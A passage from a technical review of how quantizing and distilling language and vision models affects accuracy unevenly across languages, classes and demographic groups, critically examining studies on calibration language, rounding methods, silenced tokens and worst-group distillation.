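| Japanese | 49.2 → 44.2 | 59.0 → 53.2 | 34.9 → 27.4 | 59.0 → 55.1 |
| Arabic | 36.9 → 36.2 | 48.6 → 37.2 | 34.7 → 27.2 | 55.4 → 52.7 |
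| Hindi | 49.2 → 44.9 | 56.8 → 52.9 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 3.6 → 1.5 |
| Swahili | 35.9 → 30.4 | 49.2 → 42.0 | 11.1 → 1.2 | 29.9 → 23.0 |
| Yoruba | 13.3 → 14.3 | 23.0 → 18.2 | 16.3 → 5.6 | 3.6 → 2.4 |

Gemma 4 E4B lost 4.3 points in English, 3.9 in Hindi and 11.4 in Arabic. Soualhi gives standard errors of 1.4 to 1.9 points for individual scores, so the English and Hindi losses are indistinguishable, while the Arabic loss is too large to be chance. But the loss in Arabic isn't always large. It was only 0.7 points for the smaller Gemma model and 2.7 for the larger Qwen model.

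Scores at or below chance need to be treated separately. Before quantization, Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6% in Hindi, well below what guessing would earn. A model can score that low only if it often fails to give a valid answer, as the quantized models do in Soualhi's logs. The unquantized model scored 85% on another test written in Hindi, so it had some ability in the language. Its 3.6% therefore mainly reflects a failure to answer in the required form, which quantization didn't cause.

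Soualhi nevertheless treats Hindi in Qwen 3.5 as a counterpart to Arabic in Gemma 4, and concludes that each model family collapses on certain scripts. Quantization caused the loss in Arabic, but the Hindi score was already so low before quantization that it could hardly fall further.

A score that drops below chance during quantization may reflect invalid answers rather than lost language ability. Qwen 3.5 2B's Russian score fell from 23.6% to 7.5%, probably because quantization made the model much more likely to give such answers. A user would still notice this failure, but it isn't the same as forgetting Russian, since the model's score on the other test's Russian questions fell only from 76% to 70%.

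If we leave out scores that started below 20%, other languages lost more than English on average in three of the four models. They lost 6.1 points against 4.3 for English in Gemma 4 E4B, and 9.9 against 5.4 in Qwen 3.5 2B. In Qwen 3.5 4B, other languages lost 3.1 points while English gained 0.2. In Gemma 4 E2B, other languages lost less than English, 3.7 points against 4.9. NF4 doesn't use calibration data, so an English calibration sample can't have caused these gaps.

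### Do translated questions exaggerate the damage?

In the other test, Global PIQA, the model picks which of two options makes practical sense, so guessing would score 50%. One version has questions written in each language with local content, and the other has a single set of questions translated into every language. Soualhi argues that quantization leaves a model's knowledge of a language mostly intact but damages the internal links that let it handle translated material. The main example is Qwen 3.5 4B, which lost 1.0 point on questions written in Swahili and 11.7 points on questions translated into it.

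That example is weak evidence. The model scored 42.7% on the translated Swahili questions before quantization, already below chance. The steps between scores imply that each version has about 100 questions per language, so the drop is 12 questions. Soualhi also had the models pick their words partly at random on this test, which adds noise.

Other languages in the same model lost more on native questions than on translated ones. Hindi lost 9.0 points on native questions and gained 2.9 on translated ones, while Yoruba lost 8.0 on native questions and 3.9 on translated ones. The average loss across all four models and eight languages was 2.4 points on native questions and 3.2 on translated ones. That difference is too small to support a claim about separate mechanisms.

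There is still good reason to prefer native questions, because translated ones may contain errors or describe unfamiliar situations. Either problem lowers a model's score before compression, which leaves less room for it to fall. All four models scored lower on translated Yoruba questions than on native ones, and every translated Yoruba score was far below 50%.

### Did 8-bit quantization destroy a model's Bengali?

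Quantization had drastically different effects on three models in a study of Bengali, also called Bangla, which has more than 230 million speakers in South Asia. Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models*, compared full-precision models with 8-bit versions on five tests:

| Test | Chance level | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
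|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 25% | 36.9 → 23.3 | 35.8 → 33.3 | 44.0 → 44.6 |
| Everyday reasoning | 20% | 44.0 → 18.8 | 43.3 → 43.2 | 45.1 → 45.6 |
| Elementary science | 25% | 58.4 → 26.8 | 56.7 → 56.7 | 54.5 → 54.3 |
| Physical common sense | 50% | 64.1 → 49.7 | 55.9 → 56.4 | 61.7 → 61.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 50% | 53.9 → 50.9 | 91.4 → 90.7 | 85.4 → 85.4 |

Llama's and Qwen's scores barely changed, except that Llama lost 2.5 points on the exam questions. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, fell to about chance on every test. Hossain and colleagues conclude that quantization harms reading comprehension less than reasoning. But GPT-OSS's reading score was already close to chance before quantization, so it had little room to fall.

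Hossain and colleagues didn't test the models in English, so their study can't show that the models lost more in Bengali than in English. They compare the GPT-OSS losses with typical English losses from other research, but that research used different models and methods. They offer the idea that quantization especially affects Bengali only as a hypothesis.

8-bit rounding is also a doubtful cause of the collapse. The researchers downloaded the quantized GPT-OSS from a different source, and its name, gpt-oss-20b-ShiningValiant3-W8A16, suggests that someone had also trained it further. It was the only model they tested in the GGUF format and the only one with 20 billion weights. An English test of the same file would have helped. If English performance had also fallen to chance, the likely cause would be a faulty or mismatched file; otherwise, the result would be striking evidence of unequal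 damage.

### What predicts the loss?

Bit width is the best single guide to whether a quantized model loses more in other languages than in English. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) asked five models to find a piece of information hidden in a very long text, in 26 languages. 8-bit methods changed average accuracy by between −1.3 and +1.9 points, in English, high-resource and low-resource languages alike. 4-bit methods lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 4.6 points in English and by up to 14 points in other languages. The gap can be wider below 4 bits. In 3-bit tests reported in *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026), one model's perplexity rose 1.35-fold in English and 4.37-fold in Arabic.

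An 8-bit model can still lose more accuracy than a 4-bit one if the quantization method doesn't suit the model. In *OWL* (2025), which tests how well models recall passages from world literature, the 8-bit Llama-3.1-70B lost up to 25 points on some translated passages, while the 4-bit version often matched the unquantized model. Mekala and colleagues also found that the standard 8-bit recipe damaged this model, and restored its accuracy by adding a step that evens out very large activations. The recipe therefore probably caused the damage, rather than the number of bits.

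Larger models usually lose less than smaller ones from the same family. The two Command models and the three sizes of Qwen3 fit this pattern, and in Soualhi's tests the smaller models lost an average of 5.8 points and the larger ones 4.1. Size is a poor predictor of loss across families, however. With NF4, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points on the multilingual search task, while Qwen-2.5-72B gained 0.6. That 59-point loss alone lowers the five-model average by almost 12 points, so it probably accounts for most of the 14-point average loss in other languages.

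The loss also depends on the task and the length of the input. In the Command models, maths scores fell more than multiple-choice exam scores. In Soualhi's tests, chemistry and physics questions lost about 7.5 points, twice as much as law and psychology. In Mekala and colleagues' experiments, 4-bit losses on the search tasks grew as the text got longer. Short multiple-choice tests, the easiest kind to run in many languages, are therefore likely to understate the loss.

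At 4 bits, the amount of training text is a weaker guide to which languages lose most. It fits the Command results moderately well and the 2-bit translation results better, but Mekala and colleagues found no consistent difference in losses between high- and low-resource languages. With NF4, the high-resource languages lost 14 points and the low-resource ones (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil) lost 8.4. Low starting scores can hide damage to rare material. When the same models wrote short biographies in English, accuracy fell most for the most famous people, by up to 3.7 points, probably because the models already got so little right about obscure ones.

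Script is the least reliable of the five predictors. Mekala and colleagues found slightly larger losses in non-Latin scripts with 4-bit GPTQ, but larger losses in Latin-script languages with NF4. In studies where non-Latin scripts lost more, those languages often had less training text or lower scores before quantization. For methods that use calibration data, the language of that data may also affect the losses, and Chimoto and colleagues tested this directly.

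## Why does quantization hurt some languages more than others?

Researchers have proposed four main causes: calibration text that is nearly always English, a few unusually large weights, words that the model splits into many tokens, and weaker knowledge of languages with little training text. Calibration is the best tested, because researchers can change the language of the calibration text and keep everything else the same. That language matters a lot for GPTQ and much less for other methods. Calibration can't be the whole cause, because quantization still hurts some languages more than others without calibration text.

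### How can English text decide what a model keeps?

After GPTQ rounds a weight, it changes the weights it hasn't rounded yet to offset the error. To work out these changes, Frantar and colleagues use a matrix that records how the layer's inputs vary together in the calibration text:

H = 2XXᵀ + λI

Each column of X holds the layer's inputs for one token, and λI is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. After rounding weight *j*, GPTQ changes each remaining weight *k* by

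(rounded weight *j* − original weight *j*) × [H⁻¹]ⱼₖ / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and GPTQ rounds the first weight from 0.26 to 0.3. The output is now too high by 0.04 times the first input. If the two inputs are always equal in the English sample, GPTQ can cancel this error by lowering the second weight by 0.04. But suppose that in Hausa text the second input is −1 whenever the first is 1. The two changes then add up to an error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, twice what plain rounding would have caused. (The second weight also has to be rounded, which this example ignores.)

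*Quantizing Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that pass data through the same layers many times. If the calibration data come only from the first pass, GPTQ can shift rounding error towards combinations of inputs that matter only in later passes. Calibrating on data from every pass lowered one model's perplexity from 15.36 to 14.89.

AWQ protects the channels with the largest average activations on the calibration text, so if that text is English, a channel that is very active only in Hausa may get no protection. However, AWQ, unlike GPTQ, doesn't alter one weight to offset the error in another, so a mismatch between the calibration language and the user's language should do less harm than with GPTQ.

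### What happened when researchers changed the calibration language?

Chimoto and colleagues quantized Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with eight calibration sets. Five were in a single language (English, French, Swahili, Chinese or isiXhosa) and three were multilingual mixes. All the sets for a given method were the same size. The researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia text in ten languages. The table shows how much Llama's perplexity rose, as a percentage of its full-precision value.

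| Language | Plain rounding | GPTQ, English text | GPTQ, text in all ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| French | 11% | 17% | 9% |
| Chinese | 16% | 29% | 13% |
| Swahili | 20% | 34% | 11% |
| isiXhosa | 22% | 29% | 12% |
| Yoruba | 24% | 28% | 12% |
| Zulu | 27% | 33% | 13% |
| Sesotho | 32% | 62% | 18% |
| Igbo | 33% | 66% | 27% |
| Hausa | 42% | 73% | 30% |

When calibrated on English text, GPTQ did slightly better than plain rounding in English but worse in the other nine languages. This result is expected if GPTQ shifts error towards weights that matter little in English, and it is the best evidence that English calibration can cause unequal damage. When calibrated on text in all ten languages, GPTQ beat plain rounding in every language, but Hausa and Igbo still lost more than twice as much as English.

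The paper's best-known result is that calibrating with the ten-language mix instead of English lowered average perplexity by 3.52, from 21.62 to 18.10. More than half of that improvement came from isiXhosa and Sesotho, which started with the highest perplexities. The mix also contained exactly the languages in the test. A mix drawn from 112 languages lowered average perplexity by 2.30.

The calibration text can change which language quantization hurts most. In Qwen, plain rounding raised perplexity by 11% in both English and Hausa, and by 6–12% in the other languages. GPTQ with English calibration raised it by 7% in English, 11% in Hausa and 17% in Chinese. Calibrating on the ten-language mix instead raised it by 9% in English and by 2–6% in the other languages.

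Other methods depended much less on the calibration language. With AWQ, no calibration set improved Llama's average perplexity by more than 0.35 over English. Chimoto and colleagues found that, in one late layer, the same channel dominated whatever the calibration language, so AWQ would have protected much the same weights each time. Calibration language also made little difference with Any4, a newer 4-bit method, or in BLOOMZ, a model trained on a more even mix of languages. In one unexplained AWQ result, Llama's perplexity in Zulu fell from 13.4 at full precision to 10.2 after quantization with English calibration. Rounding shouldn't improve a model that much, so the two figures may not be comparable.

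Some of the GPTQ results are erratic. Llama performed worse in all ten languages, including Swahili, when it was calibrated on Swahili rather than English. Chimoto and colleagues suggest that activations were smaller in the Swahili sample than in the test text, so GPTQ cut off the larger values. But their version of GPTQ leaves activations at 16 bits, so it should not need to cut any off. The Swahili sample may have been poor, since adding computer code to it lowered average perplexity from 24.88 to 19.93.

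Adding code to the ten-language mix raised average perplexity from 18.10 to 20.18, and adding maths raised it to 19.88, but adding both lowered it to 17.91. Differences of a point or two between calibration sets may therefore be chance. Code alone gave 19.26, better than English text and about as good as the 112-language mix, so varied text may help even when it isn't in the language being tested.

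The gains on tasks were small. On Global MMLU, a set of exam questions in many languages, the GPTQ version of Llama scored 48.9% with English calibration and 50.5% with the 112-language mix, each with a standard error of about 1.1 points. Averages on two other tests rose by less than a point. Global MMLU scores rose by 2.3 points in English, 1.3 in Swahili and 2.8 in Yoruba, and fell by 0.8 in French, so the gains did not clearly favour languages other than English. Swahili calibration lowered the average to 44.3%, and the French score from 57.5% to 44.0%. Chimoto and colleagues give task scores only for the quantized versions, so these results don't measure how much accuracy each language lost.

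### Why did other researchers find little effect?

Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, tested k-quantization, a common way to make GGUF files. This method runs a sample text through the model and uses the size of the activations to estimate which weights need the most accurate rounding. They calibrated Llama-3.3-70B on the same text in English, Norwegian and Malayalam, at three levels of compression down to roughly 2 bits, then asked each version questions in English and Norwegian.

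On multiple-choice questions, the differences between the English version and the Norwegian and Malayalam versions could easily be due to chance at every compression level (the smallest p-value was 0.24). On free-form questions, the most compressed Norwegian and Malayalam versions differed significantly from the English version when answering in English (p < 0.05), but not after correcting for the number of comparisons.

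Borgersen and Goodwin claim more in their title than their study design can show. Testing whether quantization harms Norwegian disproportionately requires comparing how far each language drops from its own full-precision score. Their p-values compare calibration languages with each other, so the p-values could have been the same even if Norwegian had lost twice as much as English under all three calibrations.

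The result also covers only one language besides English, Norwegian, which is closely related to English and uses the same alphabet. A 70-billion-weight model usually loses less than a smaller one when quantized. With 2,000 questions per test, the study could easily miss a difference of less than about 2 points. The multiple-choice format forced the model to pick a valid option, which the researchers acknowledge could favour the weaker versions.

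Marie and Fujita tested a smaller model in a language further from English. They made GGUF versions of Llama-3.1-8B with either English or Bengali calibration text and scored their translations with COMET:

| Translation | Full precision | Bits | English calibration | Bengali calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Bengali | 75.6 | 4 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| English to Bengali | 75.6 | 2 | 44.9 | 48.0 |
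| Bengali to English | 72.4 | 4 | 63.9 | 65.8 |
| Bengali to English | 72.4 | 2 | 72.3 | 71.5 |

The paper concludes that the calibration language matters at 2 bits but hardly at 4. This holds for translation into Bengali, although calibrating on Bengali text recovered only 3.1 of the 30.7 points lost at 2 bits. For translation from Bengali, the paper's text contradicts its table. According to the text, calibration changed the 4-bit scores by no more than 0.2 points, and Bengali calibration helped at 2 bits. In the table, Bengali calibration raised the score by 1.9 points at 4 bits and lowered it by 0.8 at 2 bits.

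The choice of English text may matter more than the choice of language. In Marie and Fujita's main experiments, which used a different English sample from Wikipedia, the 4-bit version scored 68.0 when translating from Bengali, 4.1 points higher than with the English sample in the table.

*Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) uses calibration sets in 205 languages and reports that the choice of set matters less in newer models. But all its tests were in English, so they can show whether calibrating in another language harms English but can't tell us how calibrating in English affects other languages.

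The quantization method may explain much of the disagreement. K-quantization and AWQ both use the calibration text to decide which weights to protect, but neither changes one weight to offset the error in another. The large effects of calibration language come mostly from GPTQ, which does make these adjustments.

### Does calibrating in a language protect more than fluency?

Experiments on pruning show a similar contrast between methods. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, removed half the weights from Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using calibration text in seven languages. They compared Wanda with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones, much as GPTQ compensates for rounding.

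Perplexity was usually lowest when the calibration text was in the test language. With SparseGPT, Llama's perplexity in Swahili was 28.6 after English calibration and 14.0 after Swahili calibration. The corresponding figures for Arabic were 34.4 and 17.2. Matching the language also helped with Wanda, but less.

Task scores depended less on the calibration language. Calibrating in the test language gave the best score in 18 of 25 comparisons with SparseGPT but only 8 of 25 with Wanda. It also did little to preserve factual knowledge. Llama's score for answering questions from memory in German fell from 26.8 to 10.5 after SparseGPT with German calibration, and to 9.7 with English calibration.

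Kurz and colleagues split the output of Llama's layers into a part that differs between languages and a part that languages share. Calibrating in the test language reduced the error in the language-specific part but left the error in the shared part about the same. They conjecture that the shared part carries knowledge and reasoning, which would explain why this calibration improves perplexity more reliably than task scores. When they repeated the task tests with GPTQ, calibrating in the test language again tended to help.

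### Can a later correction repair the damage?

In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas measured the damage from 3-bit GPTQ with English calibration and then tried to repair it. The two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, have about 3 billion weights each. Perplexity rose by these factors:

| Language | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Spanish | 1.60 | 1.66 |
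| French | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| Russian | 2.12 | 2.39 |
| Chinese | 2.39 | 2.89 |
| Hindi | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Japanese | 3.04 | 2.79 |
| Korean | 3.49 | 3.00 |
| Arabic | 4.37 | 3.65 |

Thomas attributes the gap to calibration on English data. That is plausible for GPTQ, but the study didn't test any other calibration language or plain rounding, so it can't separate calibration from other causes.

The repair leaves the quantized weights alone and adds a small correction to each layer's output:

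corrected output = (quantized weights) × input + ½ × A × B × input

A and B are narrow matrices, trained separately for each language. B reduces the layer's input to two numbers, and A turns them into a correction for the whole output. The matrices for one language add only 0.12% to the number of weights. Training them takes 256 passages and less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. When someone uses the model, the software has to identify the language and apply the matching correction.

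Thomas measured the share of the quantization loss that the correction recovered. In Qwen, quantization raised Arabic perplexity from 7.99 to 34.91 and the correction lowered it to 13.70, recovering (34.91 − 13.70) / (34.91 − 7.99) = 79% of the increase. Across the eight non-English languages, the correction recovered an average of 64% of the perplexity increase in Qwen and 69% in Llama. On Global MMLU, it recovered only 28% of the lost accuracy in Qwen and 17% in Llama.

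To explain this difference, Thomas measured how much quantization changed each layer's output, relative to the size of the original output. The ten worst-affected parts of Qwen were in layers 18–30 of 36, and those of Llama were in layers 7–14 of 28. Thomas argues that late errors mainly distort the final choice of token, which a small correction can fix, while early errors spread through all the later layers and disrupt the steps needed to answer a question.

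A further experiment gives this explanation mixed support. Correcting only the first half of Llama's layers recovered about 10 percentage points more of the perplexity loss than correcting all of them, and 43 points more than correcting only the second half. But it recovered only 9.5% of the lost accuracy, compared with 17% for correcting all layers. If early errors limited accuracy, correcting only the early layers should have helped. In Qwen, correcting the second half worked no better than correcting the first, although the second half contains all the worst-affected layers. The perplexity figures are also uncertain, because correcting all layers recovered 19–22% of the loss for Chinese in this experiment but 71–76% in the main results.

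A simpler explanation is that the corrections learned to predict web text. Thomas trained them to lower perplexity on web pages and then measured perplexity on other pages from the same collection. The comparison with LQER, a method that calculates a correction of the same size directly from the rounding errors, fits this explanation. In Qwen, LQER recovered 5.5% of the perplexity loss and 13% of the lost accuracy. Thomas's corrections recovered more than 11 times as much of the perplexity loss but only about twice as much of the lost accuracy. Training the same corrections on the full-precision model would show how much of the improvement is unrelated to quantization.

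The corrections also provide only limited evidence that quantization damages each language in its own way. In a test on four languages, using a separate correction for each language recovered 65.4% of the perplexity loss, while a single correction trained on all four recovered 64.6%. The separate corrections recovered more in Arabic (79% against 70%) but less in French (38% against 54%). The pattern of damage also differs when measured by accuracy instead of perplexity, since accuracy in both models fell at least as much in English as in Japanese.

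### Do a few very large weights explain the losses?

Quantization can hurt some languages more than others even when the method uses no calibration text. Plain rounding damaged Llama-3.1-8B more in Hausa than in English, and losses under NF4 were also uneven, so calibration text cannot explain these differences.

Soualhi suggests that models rely on a few unusually large weights for some languages, and that NF4 damages these weights by shrinking them. This is a conjecture, because the study didn't measure the weights or test what happens when they are left unchanged. It also doesn't match how NF4 works. Like plain rounding, NF4 sets its scale by the largest weight in each group, so it distorts the smaller weights most.

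Soualhi also suggests that less prominent languages rely on smaller weights, which quantization does not damage. That might explain why Gemma 4 E4B lost more in Arabic than in Hindi, but it would also mean that quantization hurts rare languages less, when the pattern to be explained is that it hurts them more. A direct test would keep the groups with the largest weights at 16 bits and check which languages recover.

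### Do languages suffer because their words are split into more tokens?

A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, tends to keep common English words whole and split words in other languages into several tokens. The model can make a mistake on each token, so rounding errors might build up more in those languages.

*The Token Tax* (2025) reports that full-precision models tend to score lower in languages with more tokens per word. This pattern appeared in all 50 combinations of ten models and five subjects, and was statistically significant in 24. But languages with more tokens per word also tend to have less training text, so the study can't separate the two causes. It also doesn't show that splitting words into more tokens makes quantization more harmful.

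Soualhi blames token splitting for the collapse of Qwen 3.5 2B in Russian, but the 4B model from the same family gained 1.6 points. If the two models share a tokenizer, as models in one family usually do, token splitting can't explain why only the smaller one collapsed.

Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested a related idea on 429 rare English words. If splitting words causes the damage, models with larger vocabularies should lose less, because their tokenizers should split fewer rare words. The researchers compressed 27 models, ranging from 0.35 to 14 billion weights, to about 2.6 bits per weight. Vocabulary size had almost no correlation with how well a model kept its ability to define the words (0.12), while the number of weights had a much stronger one (0.72). Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights have the same vocabulary, but the smaller one lost 66.6%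 of its score on definitions and the larger one 3.6%.

This is evidence against the token-splitting explanation, but it isn't decisive, because vocabulary size is only a rough guide to how a tokenizer splits particular words, and all the words were English. A stronger test would compare equally rare words that the same tokenizer splits into different numbers of pieces.

### Can rounding make some tokens impossible to produce?

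*Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (Pappalardo, 2026) demonstrated another mechanism that needs no calibration text. A language model's last layer has a row of weights for each token, which the model multiplies by its current activations to get the token's score. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, a token that can never score highest will never appear. Quantization can cause this by making two rows identical. With a step of 0.1, for instance, the rows (0.12, 0.29) and (0.14, 0.31) both become (0.1, 0.3). The two tokens then always get the same score, so neither can have the highest score on its own.

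Tokens that were rare in training tend to have short rows that lie close together, so rounding merges them most easily. When Pappalardo rounded Qwen2.5-0.5B to 8 bits, 834 more tokens became impossible to produce, including 550 of the model's 2,550 Thai tokens but only 12 of its 94,739 Latin-alphabet tokens. Across all the settings tested, from 8 bits down to 2, the model lost 27% of its Korean tokens, 23% of its Thai tokens and 0.3% of its Latin ones.

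Rounding the last layer to 8 bits did no measurable harm. Qwen's reading-comprehension score in Thai was 32.1% before the rounding and 35.3% afterwards. In Wikipedia text in 34 languages, the tokenizer never used any of the tokens lost to rounding, because it encoded the same words with other tokens. Many quantized models, including those made with the standard NF4 software, keep the last layer at 16 bits, so rounding that layer can't explain the NF4 losses. GGUF files usually do round it.

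At lower precision, quantization can do harm by making some tokens impossible to produce. In one 3-bit version of GPT-2, a small English model from 2019, this happened to 70 number tokens. Pappalardo found 52 places in a sample of Wikipedia text where the original model correctly predicted a digit that the quantized model could not produce.

### Do models store rare languages less securely?

If a language is rare in the training data, the model may store information about it in fewer weights, with less duplication, so rounding errors do more damage. The gradient-and-curvature account of pruning is another reason to expect greater damage to these languages, since it applies to any small change in the weights, including rounding.

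The most direct evidence comes from Singh and colleagues' tests of rare English words. They analysed seven models with fewer than 2 billion weights by word frequency, and six lost more on rarer words. When they added common words for comparison, the losses were larger on rare words in all eight models they checked at this size, and the difference was statistically significant in six. The models could often still use a word they could no longer define. At full precision, Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. After heavy quantization, it called the word a possible misspelling of "dire" but still wrote a sentence about taking a dirge through Europe.

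Rare languages may behave like rare words. This would fit Marchisio and colleagues' finding that languages with less text tend to lose more at 4 bits. But plain rounding harmed Qwen2.5-7B no more in Hausa than in English, and Qwen 3.5 4B lost 3.6 points in Chinese, one of its main training languages, while its English score barely changed. The evidence is also correlational, because rare languages differ from common ones in script, grammar and text quality as well as in quantity. To test the explanation directly, researchers could train otherwise identical models with different amounts of text in one language, quantize them without calibration data and compare the losses.

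## Does distillation spare small groups and rare languages?

Distillation can harm a small group in a way that pruning and quantization can't, because the student is trained on the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. It can also help, and in one large translation project the rarest languages gained the most. The effect seems to depend largely on how well the teacher performs on that group.

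Comparing the student with its teacher shows what users lose when a developer replaces the large model with the small one, but part of that loss comes from the student's size. To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers compare the student with a model of the same size trained on ordinary labels.

### How does a student copy its teacher's mistakes?

In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) give the usual loss for one training image:

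loss = (1 − α) × [−log s(true label)] + α × [sum over all labels k of t(k) × (−log s(k))]

Here s(k) is the student's probability for label k, t(k) is the teacher's, and α sets the teacher's influence, from 0 to 1. The two parts of the loss combine into a single target, (1 − α) × true label + α × teacher's probabilities. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match that target.

Suppose the training set contains very few lynxes, and the teacher is 85% sure that one of them is a cat:

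| | Lynx | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Student's target, α = 0.5 | 55% | 42.5% | 2.5% |
| Student's target, α = 0.8 | 28% | 68% | 4% |
| Student's target, α = 0.8, softened teacher | 43% | 38% | 19% |

Once α exceeds about 0.57, the student lowers its loss by predicting "cat". The last row uses a temperature of 4, which means dividing the teacher's raw scores by 4 before converting them to probabilities. This lowers the probability the teacher gives to its wrong answer and leaves the true label slightly ahead.

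If the teacher mislabels one ordinary cat, the student will still learn the correct label from thousands of other cat photographs, but a rare class has few other examples to offset such an error.

A large teacher has often memorized the labels of its own training images, so it seldom gets those wrong. The student can still pick up the mistakes the teacher makes on new images, because it learns to respond as the teacher does. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) showed that a student can pick up how its teacher responds to images unlike any the student trained on. They trained a teacher to ignore changes in colour, and it gave the same answer to an image and a recoloured copy 92.5% of the time. A student that never saw recoloured images in training did so 82.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the same network trained without a teacher.

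### Do the hardest classes lose accuracy?

Lukasik and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether distillation helps every class. On ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, they compared distilled students with identical networks trained on ordinary labels. With a ResNet-34 as both teacher and student, average accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but accuracy on the ten worst classes fell by 2.6 points. With a smaller ResNet-18 as the student, average accuracy rose by 0.15 points and accuracy on the ten worst classes fell by 3.6 points. The ten worst classes are those on which each network is least accurate, so they may differ between the distilled and ordinary networks.

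The researchers also made a "long-tailed" version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The table shows accuracy when teacher and student were the same size. AdaAlpha is one of the paper's two proposed corrections.

| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary labels | Distillation | AdaAlpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | All | 76.38% | 76.35% | 76.57% |
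| ImageNet | Worst ten | 23.64% | 22.02% | 23.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | All | 73.31% | 75.24% | 75.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | Worst ten | 52.12% | 54.65% | 56.42% |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | All | 43.22% | 45.39% | 48.57% |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | Worst ten | 2.33% | 0.87% | 4.20% |

Distillation helped even the worst classes of ordinary CIFAR-100. On the long-tailed version, accuracy on the worst ten classes was already so low that distillation could hardly reduce it (random guessing would score 1%). Rarity alone doesn't predict harm, because in a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy on the worst class rose from 60.3% to 64.7%.

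The teacher's confident errors are a better guide to where the student loses accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the long-tailed CIFAR-100 classes into ten sets by the teacher's accuracy. In five of them, the teacher on average gave some wrong label a higher probability than the right one, and the student was generally less accurate than the teacher on those sets. This correlation fits the explanation that the student copies the teacher's errors, but doesn't prove it.

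Distillation can also harm some demographic groups. When models used census records to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000, distillation raised average accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered accuracy by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

AdaAlpha gives each class its own α, which it calculates from images held back from training:

α for a class = average of (teacher's probability for the true label − its mean probability for the other labels), or 0 if that is negative

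If the teacher scored every lynx like the one above, the average would be 0.10 − 0.45 = −0.35. Because that is negative, α would be 0, and the student would train on lynxes using only the true labels. AdaAlpha recovered most of the loss on ImageNet's worst classes and more than made up the loss on long-tailed CIFAR-100. The second correction, AdaMargin, adds a larger penalty for mistaking a hard class for an easy one. It did best on the single worst class of CIFAR-100, but training failed on the long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

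Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, found that distillation shifts accuracy between classes even when all have about the same number of images. They trained five networks of each kind and tested every ImageNet class for a change relative to overall accuracy. At a distillation temperature of 10, 408 of the 1,000 classes differed significantly between distilled and ordinary ResNet-18 students. At a temperature of 2, only 77 did, and about 50 would be expected by chance. The changes went in both directions. Higher temperatures also left fewer differences between student and teacher, so the student took on the teacher's strengths and weaknesses.

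Distillation can make a student model fairer. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou trained networks to recognize smiles in CelebA and measured the gap between young and older people in the rate of correct or false detections, whichever gap was larger. It was 4.7 points for the teacher, 6.1 for a student trained without distillation and 5.0 for a student distilled at a temperature of 10. In a test on detecting toxic posts, the gap between racial groups was 1.1 points for the teacher, 6.4 for a student trained without distillation and 3.0 for one distilled at a temperature of 9. Distillation therefore reduced the unfairness that came with a smaller network, but the racial gap was still wider than the teacher's. The benefit did not continue at temperatures of 20 or more, where the teacher's probabilities are nearly equal and give the student little to learn from.

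### What does protecting the worst group cost?

A developer can also change the student's training objective. In *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) replaced the average loss with the loss on the worst-performing class. They applied this to the teacher, the student or both, and added a setting that balances worst-class accuracy against accuracy averaged over the classes. They report students with better worst-class accuracy than their teachers.

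*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (Vilouras, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar method for groups that each contain examples with different labels. At every step, the software multiplies each group's weight by *e* raised to (0.01 × the group's loss), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 2.0 and 0.5, the group with the higher loss has 82% of the weight after 100 steps.

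The test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The worst-served group is usually one of the rare combinations of bird and background. The teacher had already been trained with group weights.

| Network | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (ResNet-50) | 90.9% | 86.8% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary distillation | 95.2% | 78.0% |
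| ResNet-18, group-weighted distillation | 86.6% | 81.7% |
| ResNet-18, group weights but no teacher | 86.0% | 79.6% |

Under ordinary distillation, the student beat its teacher by 4.3 points on average but scored 8.8 points lower on the worst group. The formula used throughout this subject gives unequal damage of 8.8 + 4.3 = 13.1 points. A developer who checked only the average would have seen an improvement.

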